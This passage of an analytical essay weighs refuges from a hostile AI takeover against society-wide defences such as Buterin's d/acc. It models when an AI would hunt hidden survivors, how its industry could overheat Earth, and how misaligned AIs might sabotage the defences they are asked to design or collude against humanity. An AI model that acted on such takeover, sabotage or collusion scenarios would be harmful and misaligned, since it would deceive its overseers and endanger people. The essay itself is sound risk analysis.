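An AI in control can also get people to hunt for those in hiding. In the occupied Netherlands in 1943, a group of about 50 Dutch bounty hunters handed over 8,000 to 9,000 Jews, many of them in hiding, and were paid for each person. They relied on tips from neighbours. An AI with money or food to offer could get similar help without robots. A refuge that trades with nearby villages therefore risks being reported, even if its traders bring no devices home.

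### Death by side effect

People in hiding could also die even if an AI never attacked them. AISafety.info, a website written by specialists and volunteers, accepts in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that an AI might ignore remote groups. But it argues that a superintelligence in control of the world could keep expanding its industry until that industry covered the land, captured the sunlight or heated the planet beyond what people can bear.

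Waste heat shows how quickly this could happen. All the energy that people use ends up as heat, and they use about 20 terawatts. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry starts at 20 terawatts and doubles every year. The time until its waste heat equals a tenth of the absorbed sunlight is

log₂(12,200 / 20) ≈ 9.3 years

A tenth more heat would warm the planet by at least 6°C, and probably much more, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If the industry grew by 3% a year, it would take about 217 years to reach the same point. In either case, most of the energy would have to come from nuclear power or sunlight collected in space, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

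Choosing a better site barely helps if growth is that fast. A cold island that could withstand twice as much extra heat as a tropical village would last only one year longer.

This and RAND's conclusion that extinction was implausible in its scenarios unless somebody intended it can both be right. RAND studied attacks using nuclear weapons, diseases and greenhouse gases, while AISafety.info describes what happens after an AI has taken control and begun to build. If both are right, RAND's first requirement, the goal of killing everyone, applies only before the AI takes control.

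AISafety.info lists several ways people could still survive. Developers might never build a superintelligence, or might give it human values or keep it under control. People might stop a superintelligence partway through a takeover. It might also value people slightly, perhaps because of a deal.

That last possibility matters because an AI could spare Earth while giving up very little. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and some forecasters in the tournament thought an AI might look for resources in space instead. An AI that placed even a tiny value on human life could let Earth keep its share of sunlight. However, its first factories would probably be on Earth, where the materials and machines already are, so sparing the planet would slow its early growth. It would have no reason to accept even a small loss if it placed no value on people.

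### When hunting survivors would pay

A. Nobody, writing under a pseudonym about why billionaires' bunkers would not save them, thinks an AI would hunt down every last person, because a single survivor would pose some risk to it, however small, and a rational AI would remove any risk it could. Animals are different, on this view, because no animal would try to shut the AI down. This answers the raccoon comparison, but it leaves out the resources the AI would need for the search.

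An AI gains by searching for a group of survivors if

p × D > C

where p is the chance that the group would interfere with the AI, D is the damage it could do, and C is the cost of finding and killing it. (This assumes that a search always succeeds.) The table below measures D and C in hours of the AI's total industrial output. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | p | D | p × D | If a search costs 5 hours | If a search costs 0.005 hours |
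|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker with engineers, computers and radios | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 hours | 100 hours | Search | Search |
| Farming village without electronics | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 hours | 0.01 hours | Ignore | Search |
| The same village after it rebuilds some industry | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 hours | 10 hours | Search | Search |

Isolation lowers both p and D. Villagers with no network connection can't break into the AI's computers, and they may not know where those computers are. Going without technology therefore protects a group both by cutting off the AI's reach and by giving the AI less reason to look for it. Weapons and radio equipment, which many people would want to take into a bunker, have the opposite effect.

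Cheap machines lower C, and the cost of a search may already be modest. Earth has about 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land. If one drone can survey 50 square kilometres a day, 10,000 drones would need 260 days to survey it all. Russia sends at least 10,000 drones at the Kherson region in four weeks. Those short-range drones could not reach the middle of a jungle without bases nearby, so a real search would cost more. But an AI that was already surveying the land for minerals would find most villages at no extra cost.

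A search becomes less attractive if survivors are worth something to the AI alive. If V is that value, the condition becomes

p × D > C + V

If V equals one hour of output, the AI would leave the farming village alone even if searching took no resources, but it would still attack the bunker. Falling machine costs can bring C close to zero without affecting V. In the long run, a harmless village's safety therefore depends more on whether the AI values people at all than on how well the village hides.

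A supporter of A. Nobody's view could reply that D is enormous, because survivors who destroyed the AI would deprive it of its entire future, perhaps billions of years. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that would justify almost any search. This argument is most plausible soon after a takeover, when the AI runs in a limited number of data centres. Once it has copies all over the Solar System, a village can't do it much harm. But searches would also take fewer resources over the same period, and nobody knows whether the threat or the resources needed would fall faster.

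The essay is also inconsistent about the threat. It says that small groups living off the grid would not be a long-term danger because they would soon die out without industry or medicine, so the AI could wait. If so, hunting them would be a waste. The claim that they would soon die out is also doubtful, since people farmed without industry for thousands of years.

The essay's argument that stored supplies, spare parts and specialists run out is more convincing for bunkers than for farming villages. Its claim that there may be no habitable world left outside applies to both and repeats the side-effect argument.

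### Which outcomes a refuge improves

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all real influence over the future. For someone planning a refuge, these correspond to everyone dying, a small group surviving, or people living under an AI's rule.

A refuge is most useful when it lets a small group survive a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. For that to happen, the danger has to end before the refuge fails. For example, an AI might release a disease and then shut down because nobody outside is left to run its power stations. People in a refuge that kept the disease out would outlast the AI and could resettle the planet.

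A refuge does much less for people living under an AI's rule. If the AI lets billions of people live, they don't need a refuge to stay alive. It might give its members more independence, but only for as long as the AI allows it, so they would be as powerless as everyone else over anything that mattered to the AI.

The cases in which a refuge decides the outcome may be rare. Take 100 hostile takeovers and suppose, purely as an illustration, that they end like this:

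- In 50, people live under the AI's rule.
- In 30, the AI's industry eventually makes Earth unliveable.
- In 10, the AI hunts down every survivor.
- In 10, the AI kills most people and then breaks down or leaves.

A refuge can save humanity only in the last group. If remote peoples survive anyway in eight of those ten cases, a refuge prevents extinction in two cases out of 100. The figure should be higher for someone who expects more breakdowns because AI will depend on human maintenance for a long time, and close to zero for someone who expects a superintelligence with its own robots.

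The places that do best in other disasters may not be the best refuges from an autonomous AI. *No Place to Hide?* finds that Australia is resilient to the widest range of catastrophes but still depends on trade and cooperation with other countries. Australia also has data centres, mines and a modern army, so an AI would have good reasons to take control of it. An AI would have less reason to take control of a poor farming district far from any mine, though the district would cope worse with a famine.

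People who survive in a refuge may never be able to rebuild civilisation. Whether the refuge has still succeeded depends on why extinction is bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of public attitudes, describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone now alive. On that view, a disaster that spares 500 people is almost as bad as one that spares nobody, and the benefit of the refuge is the 500 lives it saves. The philosopher Derek Parfit, by contrast, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also end the rest of human history.

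Parfit's view makes refuges look very valuable, but only if the survivors can recover. Sienicki and Sienicki classify a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe even if people remain alive, because humanity has lost most of its potential. They warn that a long failure to recover does not prove recovery is impossible. A surviving population that has lived by farming for 1,000 years might still rebuild in the next 1,000 if nothing prevents it.

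An AI still in control could stop survivors from rebuilding civilisation. AISafety.info notes that an AI may see remote people as harmless only until they start to rebuild. In the table above, the farming village is safe while searches take a lot of resources, but becomes worth attacking once it has some industry. The survivors would then be safe only if they stayed poor, and their children would go on dying of diseases that people today can cure.

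Rebuilding would also take so long that small yearly risks add up. If it takes 20,000 years, as Hanson estimates, a group with a one in 10,000 chance of being wiped out each year has about a 14% chance (0.9999^20,000) of surviving until it has recovered. Survivors who kept more knowledge and better tools could rebuild faster, but an AI that was still watching would notice them sooner.

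## Defending the whole society instead of a refuge

A refuge protects a few hundred people and leaves billions exposed. The main alternative is to make society so hard to attack that nobody needs a refuge. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, calls his version of this strategy defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

Buterin doubts that hiding will keep working. In *My techno-optimism* he points out that opponents of a bad government could once regroup somewhere remote. A government with modern surveillance and AI may leave them nowhere to do so, and an AI system in power would have the same tools.

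### What defensive acceleration means

Buterin proposed d/acc in 2023 as an alternative to effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technology in general. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power, so that nobody has to trust a central protector. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) treats these as separate axes, defence versus offence and small groups versus big ones. For example, a national missile shield is defensive but only a government can run one, while a village can install its own solar panels.

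Buterin divides defence into four categories:

| Category | What it protects against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | Weapons and broken supply chains | Solar power for every home or village |
| Protection from disease | Natural and engineered germs | Filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air |
| Cyber defence | Break-ins to computers | AI that finds flaws in a program before its release |
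| Defence of information | Scams and false claims | Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X |

An anti-drone net belongs in the top row, but Buterin is more interested in supplies than in military equipment. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so local food and power could save more people than missile defences. He separates the two computer categories by asking whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can when someone breaks into a bank account, but often can't when someone posts a political claim. Community Notes therefore shows a correction only when people from across the political spectrum approve it, instead of relying on an official judge of truth.

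Buterin rejects slowing technology down as a defence. In *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up essay, he argues that delay gives up too much and that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. A farming village without electronics also depends on restraint, but only from its own members, which is much easier to get than worldwide restraint.

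### The argument from Switzerland

Buterin believes that easy defence helps free institutions survive. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He attributes the survival of this system partly to good political strategy and partly to mountains, which he told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024 had protected Switzerland when the Nazis surrounded it. He contrasts this with the Eurasian steppe, where open ground made conquest easy and rulers harsh. He wants technology to make the world easier to defend, as the mountains did for Switzerland.

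Switzerland's mountains did not stop French troops from invading in 1798 and replacing its government. In the Second World War, the Swiss army planned to use the Alps as a refuge if Germany attacked, which would have left most of the population undefended in the lowlands. Switzerland also sold goods to Germany and let German trains use the Alpine tunnels, which gave Germany reasons besides the terrain to leave it alone. Mountains alone don't explain Swiss institutions either, since Afghanistan is also mountainous and doesn't have them.

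Easy defence can also protect a tyrant. Castles were defensive, but they helped lords control the peasants outside. Buterin says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval lords in castles, which is why he insists on decentralisation. He thereby concedes that defence alone doesn't produce freedom, and that it matters who owns the defences.

His other example, the upland societies of South-East Asia known as Zomia, shows how terrain can stop protecting people. The political scientist James C. Scott described how these societies escaped the control of lowland states, but wrote that his account largely stops applying after 1945. By then, roads, aircraft and telephones had brought the hills within the states' reach.

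The comparison works best for defences that rely on physics. A mountain slows any army on foot, and a filter catches particles of a given size whoever released them. The comparison works poorly for software, because a single flaw can let an attacker into every copy at once, whereas an invader has to cross each mountain pass separately. Somebody also has to design, build and update a technological defence, unlike a mountain. Most of the later debate over AI concerned who would do that.

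### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments and covers open land with factories. In mid-2030 it secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill survivors in bunkers and submarines.

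In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin disputed the assumption that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet medicine in the story cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings. He expects superhuman AI later than it arrives in the story, but he didn't contest the date or whether such an AI would be dangerous.

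His case on disease comes with rough numbers. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests that tell people to stay at home by 3, and a general boost to the immune system by 1.5. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so with all three measures the figure becomes

15 / (4 × 3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.83

An outbreak dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. But the calculation assumes that everyone has the protection and that all three measures work. If only half of all transmission happens in places with clean air, clean air reduces transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and each patient infects about two people. If the tests also fail to detect a new germ, each patient infects more than six. Unlike a refuge, which can protect 500 people by itself, this defence needs most of the world to take part.

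Buterin rejects the idea that disconnection is the best available defence for computers, as it was in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, where only ships without networks survived a cyberattack. He expects software makers to run the same flaw-finding AI as the attackers and fix their programs before release. He admits that an attacker with sole access to such an AI would do well at first. Defenders using AI were the first to find the PHP flaws of October 2026, which partly supports his argument. But perhaps half of the vulnerable systems will never be repaired, which exposes a gap in it.

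To defend against persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own device that acts in their interest and warns them of manipulation. If time is short, he would give it first to politicians, officials and programmers, since their decisions matter most.

Buterin says the defences don't have to guarantee victory. A good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already has a great deal to lose. Suppose a successful attack gains the AI G and a failed one costs it L. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above

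L / (G + L)

With invented values of 5 for G and 95 for L, the AI needs to be more than 95% sure. If people could do little to punish a failed attack, so that L is also 5, the threshold falls to 50%.

Buterin lists three conditions for this to work. The AI must not control every local police force and army, it must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He calls both his own arguments and the story speculative.

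### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) republished the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and added his comments. Other researchers joined in, and their main objection was that the AI systems people need protection from would also be designing the protection.

In the story, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal, so people can't have a loyal AI on their phones. The worse ending doesn't cover what happens to rival companies, but Kokotajlo imagines that the leading companies merge with them or drive them out of business. Abram Demski, another researcher, pointed out that if a defence put an AI takeover at risk, the AIs could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version.

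Tom Davidson replied that people might catch them. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo thought this would fail for political reasons. He wrote that many people today would like AI companies to do more to limit their own power, but when a company does something weaker, the public can't agree on whether it is acting in bad faith or simply has a different opinion. An AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden suggested that a company would have real influence if its whole staff insisted on defences. Kokotajlo agreed, but he expects the company's leaders to trust their AI by then.

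The sabotage objection is much stronger against defences that are hard to test. Anyone can test an air filter by burning incense in a closed room and counting the particles left after ten minutes, and a technician can test a hand valve by turning it. A vaccine designed by AI, or millions of lines of AI-written code, would be harder to check. People who distrust the designer should therefore prefer simple defences, even if they perform slightly worse. This doesn't answer Demski's other point, that a superintelligence would probably find an attack nobody had prepared for.

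Kokotajlo also doubts that strong defences would be enough. Even if France protected its power grid and networks perfectly, it would still have to fight the robot armies that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China. A commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI could discourage people from preparing and keep a list of those who did, then shoot them when it released the disease.

### One AI far ahead, or many roughly level

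Buterin's plan needs at least one capable AI on the defenders' side, and whether there is one depends partly on how far ahead the leading AI is. He explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI improves at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant, but if improvement speeds up as they get better, a small lead grows.

If a rival follows the leader's path six months behind, the leader is twice as capable as the rival while abilities double every six months. Once abilities double every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 (2⁶) times as capable. A three-month lead would make it only 8 times as capable.

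Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too much for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a careful company by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month lead matters less, because factories and robots take years to build however clever their designer is. That seems right for a war fought with machines, but not for one fought through software, which an attacker can copy in minutes.

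Having several AIs at the same level helps only if they don't all turn out untrustworthy together. Suppose five companies each have a 50% chance of building an AI that can't be trusted. The chance that all five fail is about 3% if the failures are independent, but 50% if one shared mistake in training causes them. Demski fears the chance is close to 50%, since companies use similar methods and data.

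Untrustworthy AIs might still work against each other. Finnveden expects them to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could betray the others to humans for a reward, and that people can back such an offer with laws and courts. Thane Ruthenis objected that people cannot enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it is genuine. Finnveden also thought it less than 50% likely that humanity would make a generous enough offer, even if such an offer were all it took to prevent a takeover.

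Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a real takeover would probably be messier than his own story and that more time would help the defenders. He also shares Buterin's worry about letting one dominant AI win the race. But he disagreed with Buterin's preference for defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") over those that stop attackers. He noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible.

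Neither side has proved its case. Buterin would still have to show who builds the defences, with which AI, and how they finish before the leader can interfere. Kokotajlo asked him to write this as an alternative story of a few pages and predicted that he would get stuck. Kokotajlo's side would have to show either that one group of allied AIs will pull far ahead or that rival AIs will cooperate, and also that nobody will notice the sabotage in time. Buterin's case is stronger in a world with many competing AIs and several years to prepare.

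Buterin has also suggested a way to get those years. If he became convinced that making companies pay for the harm their AI does was not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies reauthorized them every week. Unlike the emergency internet shutdown that Vermeer studied, this would leave hospitals and household computers running. But the mechanism has to be built into the chips beforehand, and Buterin thinks that armed forces, the most likely source of a catastrophe, would try to exempt themselves.

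### Sanctuary technology

In March 2026 Buterin gave the name "sanctuary technologies" to tools that keep people independent. Blockchain Commons, a digital identity group, quotes his definition, which covers free, open-source tools for living, working and talking that are built for "robustness to outside pressures". His examples are Starlink satellite internet, the messaging app Signal, Community Notes, and AI models that run on a person's own computer. These tools are meant to stop any one side in a power struggle from winning completely.

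Vitalik Buterin's post on sanctuary tech, which Live Bitcoin News reproduces in *Why Vitalik Says Ethereum Must Build Sanctuary Tech Now*, opens with worries that include wars and surveillance by governments and companies. So the idea is mostly about power held by humans, though some of the tools might also help against an AI system.

A sanctuary in this sense is nearly the opposite of a village without electronics, which keeps AI out by having nothing for it to run on. Buterin would give each villager a computer with their own AI model, and rely on outsiders being unable to switch it off or change it. The villager keeps modern medicine and contact with the world, but has to trust the model. If its makers trained it with the same flawed methods as the AI that people fear, owning a private copy doesn't protect the villager.

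Blockchain Commons complains that some of the examples don't meet the standard, because one company owns Starlink and could change whom it serves, and Signal requires a phone number. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, set a better test that same month by asking whether the network would keep working if the foundation disappeared. Starlink fails this test because it depends on its owner, while a hand pump passes, as does an AI model stored on a laptop, for as long as the laptop lasts.

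### Hardening compared with hiding

| | Hardening society | Building a refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Everyone, if enough people take part | The people inside |
| If AI turns out safe | Less disease, fewer break-ins and scams | Little benefit, except in other disasters |
| If a dangerous AI of about human skill attacks | May stop the attack or save most people | A fallback for a few |
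| If a superintelligence attacks | May fail everywhere at once | Depends on whether the AI searches, and on what its industry does to the planet |

The biggest difference is that hardening the whole society helps people even if the danger never comes. Clean indoor air prevents ordinary infections every winter, and secure software stops human thieves. By contrast, nearly all of a refuge's cost has to be justified by its value in a disaster. Because hardening has these everyday benefits, voters don't need to agree about AI to support it. That should make funding easier to get, though it has still been hard. Buterin complained in 2024 that many useful measures against disease would need at most about $5 billion of government money and still weren't happening.

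By a rough estimate, hardening the whole society has to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly to save as many lives per dollar as a refuge. Suppose a refuge for 500 people costs $50 million, always works, and has a 10% chance of being needed. It saves 50 lives on average, at $1 million each. To match that, $5 billion spent on hardening has to save 5,000 lives on average. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of everyone dying by one in 1.6 million would be enough. The refuge's costs and odds are invented, but they are generous to it. Its supporters would have to argue instead from the future generations that its survivors could make possible.

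Still, the two strategies fail for partly different reasons, so one can back up the other. A flaw in the world's software wouldn't affect a village that uses no software. A disease that got past the world's filters might never reach an island under strict quarantine.

Some spending helps both a refuge and the wider society. Buterin favours tools that let people live without long supply chains, and he sees work on self-sufficient settlements for Mars as useful on Earth too. Better hand tools, hardy seed and vaccines that a small clinic can make would serve a city in a crisis as well as a remote village. Other spending helps only one of the two. Most cyber defence does nothing for people without computers, and a city gets no protection from a stone cellar on a remote island. Whether a solar panel helps both depends on its design. One wired directly to a pump does, but one that needs an internet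 connection is useless to the village and gives an attacker another way into the city's power supply.
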